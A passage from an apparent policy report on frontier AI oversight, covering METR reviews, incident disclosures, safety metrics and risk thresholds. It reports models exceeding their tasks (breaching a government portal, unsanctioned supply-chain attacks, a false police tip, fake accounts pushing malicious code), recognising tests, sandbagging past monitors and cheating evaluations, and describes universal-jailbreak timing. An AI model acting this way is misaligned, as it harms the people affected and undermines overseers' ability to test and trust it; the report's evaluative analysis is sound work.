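In November, METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), went deeper, drawing on extensive private data. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said that AI might start to pose this kind of risk when it doubled the pace of progress. The company had also said that this hadn't happened yet, though it was less sure than before. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier.

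The public can't fully check that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it.

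### The incidents of autumn 2026

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June, so the public learned of many of them months later. The Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare data portal in June.

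Anthropic's disclosures of 9 October included a July incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and the police could have dealt with it best in the first few days.

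The legal deadlines start only once a developer learns of an incident, so they can shorten the time a company spends deciding what to say, but not the time an incident goes unnoticed in its logs. Even if Anthropic had reported the January break-in within an hour of finding it, the report would have come seven months after it happened. The false tip probably wouldn't have triggered the state deadlines, since nobody was hurt.

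Companies also choose how to explain what happened. Calvin complains that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and later walked this back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributes the break-ins to a security failure, but also to the models' own motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A legislator who had seen only the letter could have concluded that fixing the test environment was enough. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

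Anthropic has also published embarrassing information that the state laws probably did not require it to disclose. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses parts of the August document about training a model directly on misaligned behaviour, and about unmonitored agents that had access to sensitive resources. But no outsider can tell what share of such episodes a developer has disclosed. OpenAI's 19 cases could be nearly all of those that occurred or a small fraction.

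### Interpreting the evidence and acting on it

Experts who have the evidence can still disagree about what it means. In the AISI tests of Mythos 5, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day in October. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation was better training, which would give officials reason to worry less. The other was that the newer models detected that they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour would be weak evidence of how they act in real use.

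In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure works less well as AI systems become more capable. He contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a statistical tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The company behind COMPAS keeps its method secret, but any competent statistician could assess it if a court ordered disclosure. Rost thinks that even full access to a frontier model's weights and training logs would not be enough to assess it if the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour.

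Rost rated six oversight arrangements by himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. Some of the weakest institutions oversaw the most capable systems in his sample, so he can't tell whether capability or weak oversight caused the problems. His argument also gives no reason to disclose less. Without records of what the newer models did, AISI and Anthropic could not have debated whether those models had recognised the test.

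Many published claims are too vague even for this sort of dispute. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Whether a company's monitoring is "strong" is a matter of opinion, but another scientist could examine and try to repeat a finding that monitors caught, say, 38 of 40 planted violations (an invented example). Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the debate, and outsiders could tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one.

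Disclosure is difficult because useful evidence about risk can also help competitors, as Anthropic's redactions in November show. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Confidential reports to a government could avoid this problem if the government had people who could interpret them.

So far, the companies have made the clearest changes after the disclosures. Anthropic, for example, suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The EU's AI Office used the summer's incidents as grounds to demand more information. The US government's most forceful intervention of the year, the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had little to do with any disclosure law.

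### Do disclosure duties reward saying less?

If a government punishes broken promises, a company can protect itself by promising little. Suppose one developer's framework lists ten specific tests to run before every release, and the developer completes nine. California could fine it. A second developer that promises to test "as appropriate" and runs three tests breaks no promise, so the law could penalise the more careful company. A company that searches its logs for incidents takes a similar risk, because one that never searches has less to report.

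Some of the evidence fits this objection. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development, and found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Anthropic's separate compliance framework also seems to fit the objection. But companies were using vague language before any state could fine them for breaking a framework, so the laws can't be the only cause. A $1 million fine is also small for these companies, and worries about reputation or competition may influence them more.

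Supporters of disclosure laws reply that companies can also be punished for false statements. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This rule should deter outright lies and the worst half-truths. It does much less to prevent vagueness, because a promise to act "as appropriate" can hardly be false. The rule might even encourage vagueness, since lawyers who fear that a company will be accused of misleading the public will often advise it to write less.

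Outside review is a better answer, because a reviewer can notice what a company has left out. METR caught the miscounted survey answer and the weaker monitoring, and Anthropic found the January break-in while preparing files for METR. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some review, joining Anthropic in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

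What a review can tell governments depends heavily on the reviewer's terms. Anthropic had a veto over the October review of its misalignment claims. Under a different arrangement, which began on 15 October, it gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, as well as company hardware and workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis.

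Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

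METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. A company could still end the arrangement just when a review was about to matter most. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 have a firmer legal basis, but they cover only compliance.

Legislators could give companies less reason to be vague by specifying what a framework must contain, so that an empty answer is a violation. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" is a small step towards this. Legislators could also give every outside reviewer the right METR had in November to tell readers when a company has removed evidence that affected the conclusion. Officials would then know which evidence to ask for, although they might still lack the power to obtain it.

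## What safety metrics measure and how far they can be trusted

Much of the evidence officials could ask developers for is numerical. A safety metric is a measured quantity used as evidence of how dangerous or how well protected a model is. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, with requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. The model refused 91.5% of them, which is a measure of its safeguards. Officials would also want to know how well the model can hack, whether it ever does so unasked, and whether anyone has been harmed.

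### Four kinds of metric

Capability metrics measure what a model can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every run that finished. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards because refusals would have hidden the model's ability.

Propensity metrics describe what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI told the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise and used other AI systems to simulate everything it could interact with. GPT-6 Astra sometimes went outside the exercise and attacked the software supply chain by inserting malicious code into programs that other people rely on. It did so in 29.2% of simulations, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in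 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). Two earlier OpenAI models carried out unauthorised attacks less often.

Safeguard metrics, such as the 91.5% refusal rate, measure how well a model's protections hold when people try to get past them. Harm metrics count harmful events in real use, such as break-ins or injuries. Governments care most about harm, but it is the hardest of the four to measure. Outsiders can't calculate a rate from OpenAI's 19 published cases of misbehaving agents because they don't know how many tasks the agents performed.

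A good score on one kind of metric is weak evidence about the other three. GPT-6 Astra refuses most forbidden hacking requests but is very good at hacking. A model that never goes beyond its instructions may still carry out a criminal's instructions. A model in use may have a clean record only because attackers haven't tried yet. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' scores on a standard test of ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks, so officials can't assume that a more capable model is also better protected.

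A test can also reveal something that its designers didn't set out to measure. When Mythos 5 went beyond AISI's exercise in July 2026, the institute was only comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to carry out an attack by itself. AISI ran seven models 122 times in total, and its *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of those runs, so a capability test produced evidence about propensity. Mythos 5 accounted for nine cases in 43 runs (21%) and the other six models for one in 79 (about 1%), so the combined rate of 8% doesn't describe either well.

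### Time horizon

Time horizon is a capability metric that METR developed. It expresses a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Evaluators calculate it in four steps:

1. They collect tasks of very different lengths and time skilled people on each one, or ask experts to estimate how long it would take.
2. They run the model on each task, usually several times, and record how often it succeeds.
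3. They fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task.
4. They find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function:

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracketed term is zero and the chance of success is one half. Each doubling of the task's length reduces the bracketed term by one.

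Take an invented model with *h* = 8 hours and *β* = 0.6. To find the tasks that it completes 80% of the time, set σ(x) = 0.8, which gives x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task must be 2.31 halvings shorter than eight hours, or about 1.6 hours. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Human working time | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 99% |
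| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 20% |

An employer who wants reliable work would conclude from the top of this table that the model can't do a day's work unsupervised. A government worried about hackers should look at the bottom, because an attacker who could make ten independent attempts at a 40-hour task would succeed at least once about 89% of the time. An official who hears only "eight hours" could underestimate the model's danger or overestimate its usefulness.

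The time horizon is based on how long tasks take human experts, but people also mistake it for how long the model works. Digital Today reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to finish a task that AISI thought might take a human expert about 12 hours.

AISI used METR's method in the *Trends Report*, which was published on 18 December 2025 and is still the latest edition. The report draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model, and it doesn't name the models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the report's findings will inform policy decisions.

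AISI found that the time horizon for cyber tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months or faster. On a separate set of software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, the best models completed fewer than 5% in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. In 2026 AISI reported that the cyber time horizon was doubling "every few months" and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

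The doubling time of AISI's cyber time horizon is more trustworthy than the horizon itself, because AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long its tasks take people. If the experts guessed twice the true length for every task, the calculated horizon would also be double its true value, but the doubling time would be unaffected. Neither figure measures how well a model handles work that lacks a clear goal and a clear way to check success, because evaluators mostly choose tasks that have both.

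### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people do something they couldn't otherwise do. Researchers randomly assign novices to attempt the same tasks with a model or with only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be chance probably comes from the model. Because the comparison group can use search engines, the result directly measures marginal risk.

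AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for a procedure with viruses, then scored them for feasibility on a ten-point scale. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher for people with frontier models than for people with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio of 4.7 doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. The same ratio would put the model group's success rate at about 54% if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, but at about 9% if only 2% had. The report gives the ratio but not the two success rates, which an official would need to judge how many more people could do the task.

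Following laboratory instructions is harder than writing them. AISI also ran internal studies in a wet lab (a working laboratory). It reports that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But it doesn't give the number of participants, the success rates or any results for a comparison group. More motivated participants may have both used the model more and done better work, so this link doesn't show that the model caused their success.

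*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports figures from a larger trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together represent a virology workflow. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory and received only safety training. One group had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other had only the internet.

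The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the whole workflow. The abstract of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports completion rates of 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, or about four people against five. With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect. A rough calculation from these percentages gives a 95% range for the models' effect from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so they may have been useless for this purpose or may have nearly doubled the success rate.

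Models helped novices much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Some of the 57 participants had experience in testing or prompting models, so they may have got more out of them than most beginners would. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two trials is that models supply knowledge much better than practical skill. If so, trials with novices may understate how much a model helps a trained biologist, who already has the practical skill.

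These trials are hard to run. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine procedure with bacteria. The researchers recorded how participants interacted with the AI, the equipment and one another. Interactions between participants matter because learning from one another makes the comparison between the groups less reliable.

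Trials are also slow. AISI commissioned a randomised trial with 157 participants to measure how much AI helps less skilled hackers, and RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* says it ran from September 2025 to January 2026. In April 2026 two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Even a perfect trial that ended in January would describe models that newer ones surpassed within three months.

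### Safeguard tests

The simplest safeguard score is the block rate, the share of evaluators' harmful requests, often disguised, that the model refuses or a filter stops. GPT-6 Astra's block rate was 91.5%, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of nearly five.

An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. In practice, a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, and repeated attempts may alert the company. The block rate for single requests doesn't measure how much either effect reduces a persistent attacker's chance of success.

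Block rates also need to be read alongside the share of harmless requests that the safeguards stop, because a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect block rate. Anthropic's replacement classifier for Fable 5 interrupted more harmless work than the old one did.

Another approach measures the attacker's effort. AISI's experts pose as attackers and time how long they need to find a universal jailbreak, a bypass that works across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts got past the older system's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a publicly known trick. The newer system required a new technique and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

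This measure accounts directly for an attacker's persistence and gives officials a sense of who could carry out an attack. Its results are less reassuring than a block rate, since AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. The seven-hour figure is for biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and AISI often found safeguards against other kinds of request much easier to bypass. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals from models with downloadable weights and switch off any filters.

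Expert effort measures the work needed to find a jailbreak for the first time. If the finder posts it online, the next attacker may need only minutes until the company repairs the weakness. Automation can also reduce the effort. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that takes a human expert a day to break might take such a program much less time, so an effort score is of little use without a description of the attacker's tools.

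### Zero Energy

AISI's most striking capability result came on 1 December 2026. An earlier cyber range, "The Last Ones", imitated a small company with weak defences and contained an attack route that AISI had planted. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the aim is to test whether models can find and exploit a way into a professionally reviewed network with no deliberately planted route.

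The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and AISI told it to take control of the research systems without saying how. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen in its ranges before.

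| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

News coverage emphasised a faster figure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) leads with the best single run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some stories compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent on the range. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out that people spent those months building the range, not attacking it. A fair comparison would need human attackers on the same range.

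Several features of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack. Nobody was watching the network or responding to intruders, although automatic protection was running. AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. An error in the network's setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so they began like an intruder who already had a foothold.

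Other features of the test may have made it harder. The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud services, old equipment or real users, all of which can give an attacker a way in. The models also had no help from a human expert. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for the models' ability on this kind of network, because better tools or a larger budget could only have improved the result. But the models might do worse against a real company, whose staff might notice an intruder during the 15 hours of a typical run.

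### Too little effort, and tests that are too easy

A capability score depends on how much effort evaluators put into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through better instructions, better tools and a larger computing budget. In one experiment for the *Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving the software through which a model uses its tools, and the same model's score on cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI says it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often can't retrain them for a task as a determined user might.

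The computing budget can matter even more. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) an agent may use in each attempt. AISI's 2025 experiment allowed up to 2.5 million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, so the older limit would have stopped it after about 3% of those tokens, and the model would have appeared unable to break in. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and the apparent pace of progress at the frontier. A developer that wanted a low score could get one without falsifying anything by choosing a small budget. National institutes are still working out shared guidance on such choices.

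Two evaluators can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. The security company Irregular judged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December, AISI reported that the model defeated a hardened network in all 11 completed runs. The targets differed, and an error in AISI's setup helped the model, so neither result is necessarily wrong. But an official who had read only Irregular's assessment would not have expected AISI's result.

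Evaluators call a test saturated when models get nearly every question right and it can no longer distinguish between them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94%. The six-point gap doesn't show how much better the newer model is, because scores can't exceed 100%. On Zero Energy, by contrast, one of the two models succeeded every time and the other never did.

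A perfect score can also mean that a model has already seen the answers, a problem known as contamination. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The newer flaws might be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. Either way, the 100% score didn't show how well the model would do with a new flaw.

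The Zero Energy range was saturated the first time AISI used it. Two models have solved it in every completed run, so they can be compared on it only by time and cost. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". If a range takes five months to build and is useful for only one round of testing, a government has to start building the next one before it has results from the current one.

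### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately performing badly. AISI put an AI agent into an isolated test environment and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

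A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its earlier tests for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and found no model that wrote about intending to underperform. But in a few cases, models noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied on the models' written reasoning, so it would have missed a model that underperformed without writing about it. AISI has shown that models can sandbag when told to, subtly enough that automated monitors miss it.

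The problem of models detecting tests is worst for propensity metrics. A model can't break into a network by accident, so a success is good evidence of ability whether or not the model detected that the network was simulated. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of propensity, because a model that had learned to behave well under observation would produce the same result. This makes it hard to settle the disagreement between AISI and Anthropic over why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

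Capability scores can be too high as well. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it reaches the goal by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of using the skill the evaluators wanted to measure. Evaluators have to read transcripts to find out how a model succeeded, and even then it can be unclear whether it cheated, because real attackers also look for other people's mistakes.

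### Small samples

Frontier evaluations are often expensive, so evaluators repeat them only a few times. A news story, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, reports that one version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. This apparent doubling of ability could be due to chance. If two equally good versions succeeded nine times in 20 attempts between them, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time.

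Small samples are enough to show large effects. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate is at least 78%. The policy question is much the same whether that rate is 80% or 99%.

Detecting rare failures takes far more trials. Suppose a company tests a safeguard 300 times and it never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. So the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. A 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses.

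To show with the same confidence that failures happen no more than once in a million uses, the company would need about three million trials without a failure. Even then, the trials would help only if they resembled real use. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and they may concentrate on a kind the company didn't test.

### Too weak for policy, or good enough to warn?

Sceptics can argue that these measurements are too unreliable to justify restricting a model or approving its release. Scores change with the budget and the tools, and tests become obsolete within months. Results can also depend as much on the choice of metric as on the facts. When AISI looked at how far downloadable models were behind closed ones in 2025, one index put the gap at four months and METR's time horizons put it at eight. The size of that gap affects how long defenders have to prepare.

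More fundamentally, none of the scores measures risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense. Zero Energy makes one scenario more plausible, but it doesn't show how often criminals would try it, how often defenders would stop them or how much damage would follow. The wet-lab trial shows how much a score can differ from the actual danger. Models had already beaten doctoral-level experts on AISI's biology questions, yet novices with models did no better at completing the laboratory work than novices without them.

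The opposing case rests on events in cybersecurity. The *Trends Report* showed ability rising quickly at the end of 2025, when models still struggled with multi-stage attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed one. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that its preliminary tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability, and it strengthened the safeguards. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it about a week after testing began, with tighter limits on high-risk cyber help. When AISI published its results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences.

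Defenders still had some time at that point. Recent downloadable models had matched closed ones on cyber tasks after four to seven months. If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, a comparable model without effective safeguards would become available for anyone to download between about March and June 2027. The delay may not be the same, but even a rough date helps a hospital or bank decide how urgently to repair its systems.

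These warnings came early enough for defenders to prepare and for OpenAI to adjust its release, but too late for anyone deciding whether the company should train the model. They were also a poor guide to the pace of progress. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly had to revise its forecasts upwards during 2026.

Each warning came from a test in which a model succeeded, or did well enough that its developer couldn't rule out a dangerous ability. Most of the results that soon became outdated were findings that models couldn't do something. In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) described frontier systems as "not yet reliable autonomous attackers". Within six months, two models had succeeded in all 23 of their completed runs on Zero Energy. A model may fail because of a small budget, poor tools or sandbagging, but if it succeeds and evaluators have ruled out cheating, it has the ability.

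A government can therefore trust a finding that a model has a dangerous ability more than a finding that it lacks one, and it should ask for stronger evidence before removing a precaution than before adding one. Developers already set thresholds for acting on such findings. This asymmetry concerns ability, however, and a government can infer much less from it about how likely harm is. The wet-lab trial of 2025's models found that they did not significantly help novices, but it was too small to show that the biological safeguards companies added that year were unnecessary.

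## How a measurement becomes a threshold for action

A test score changes a decision only if someone has already decided what to do at that score. OpenAI's framework, for example, required stronger safeguards for any model at its "Critical" level, so the company knew what it had to do when it gave Astra that rating. A threshold is a value, chosen in advance, above which a stated action is required. For frontier AI, governments, companies and researchers have set or proposed thresholds for the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, and how much harm it is likely to cause.

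### Computing power, capability and risk

Governments ultimately want to limit harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats capability as an imperfect stand-in for risk, because harm also depends on who uses a model and how well their targets defend themselves. Computing power is a rougher stand-in, because it predicts risk only by predicting capability, but it is the easiest of the three to measure. Risk is the hardest.

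| | Computing power | Capability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people measure | Operations used in training | Performance in evaluations | Estimated likelihood and severity of harm |
| What it stands in for | Capability | Risk | Nothing |
| How a developer could evade it | Stop training just below the line | Test with too little effort, or redefine the level | Choose assumptions that lower the estimate |
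| What makes it out of date | Better training methods | Changes in attackers or defences | New evidence about any part of the estimate |
| Main use in 2026 | EU and US state laws | Developers' safety frameworks | Other industries, such as nuclear power |

Computing power suits laws that must identify models early, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in the American states determine which developers have extra duties, not which models are too dangerous to release. Koessler and colleagues recommend using computing power in this limited way, as a first filter.

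Thresholds based on computing power become outdated quickly. Barnett's figures imply that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years, so a model with that ability could fall below even the EU's lower threshold. At the fastest rate, this would take about seven months. These thresholds also count only the computing power used to train a model, although AISI found that using more computing power to run a model during a test can reveal much more ability.

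Capability thresholds appear mainly in developers' own frameworks. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cybersecurity thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. Amazon's threshold described a model that would let a moderately skilled person find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. Magic, a smaller developer, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker must spend to discover unknown flaws. Meta's referred to flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find.

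Most of the others depended on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which a company can interpret after it has seen the result. OpenAI's 2023 draft had suggested a figure, a doubling of an attacker's productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. They also found that companies often did not specify whether the attacker was a novice or an expert. The US government's own threshold, under Executive Order 14409, is classified.

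A capability threshold can become too strict or too lax without any change in the models. The same hacking skill in a model does less harm after hospitals and banks have patched their systems, and more harm if criminal groups learn to use it well. A risk threshold accounts for such changes because it limits the harm itself. For example, a rule might forbid any release that raises the yearly chance of a billion-pound cyberattack by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

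Some existing rules specify the severity part of a risk threshold but not the probability. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, specifies more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. xAI's framework similarly defined catastrophic events as those causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Two companies could therefore agree on what counts as a catastrophe and still accept very different chances of causing one.

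### How other industries set limits

Regulators of older industries do publish probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Both figures are "per plant-year", or one plant operating for one year.

That unit appears to be a mistake. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, considers the yearly risk to an individual, usually a hypothetical person living on the site's boundary, where exposure is greatest. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a company stays responsible for an old site until the remaining radioactivity gives the most exposed person less than a one-in-a-million chance of death per year. The safety consultancy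 Risktec lists both cited figures as yearly risks to an individual member of the public. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

A risk limit set per person differs greatly from the same limit set per plant. If 1,000 people lived beside a plant and each faced a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of being killed by it, one of them would die every ten years on average. A limit of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year would allow an average of one death every 10,000 years, which is a thousand times stricter.

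The correct unit also makes the figures harder to apply to AI. A nuclear plant mostly endangers the people around it, while a frontier model could endanger people everywhere. If a model exposed each of a billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, about 1,000 would die every year, even though each person's risk was "broadly acceptable". A limit for AI would therefore have to cover total deaths as well as the risk to each person. ONR has separate targets for accidents that could kill 100 people or more.

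Regulators disagree widely about how much risk of a large accident is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on industry and country. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another, and few have worked them out from costs and benefits. Aviation regulators set limits per hour of flight. In the US, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely must not exceed one in a billion per hour.

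The British limits came out of a public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. In 1986 the inquiry's chairman recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and HSE (1988) did so. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, an operator may run a risk between the upper and lower limits only after making it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

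To meet this test, an operator must keep adding protection until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. ONR has no formula for "grossly" but starts from evidence given to the Sizewell inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks. On that basis, an operator would have to spend up to £10 million on a measure that prevented £1 million of expected harm. Unlike a single pass-or-fail line, the rule gives operators a reason to keep improving after they have met the upper limit.

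ONR does not use this numerical framework for security. It reasons that a saboteur is an "intelligent adversary" who plans around the defences, so nobody can estimate the risk the way engineers estimate the chance that a pump will fail. Its inspectors instead use the government's assessment of current threats, the attractiveness and vulnerability of each target, and the possible consequences. Hackers and terrorists who use AI are intelligent adversaries too, so the nuclear precedent supports numerical limits on accidents much better than limits on misuse.

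### Why frontier AI has capability thresholds instead

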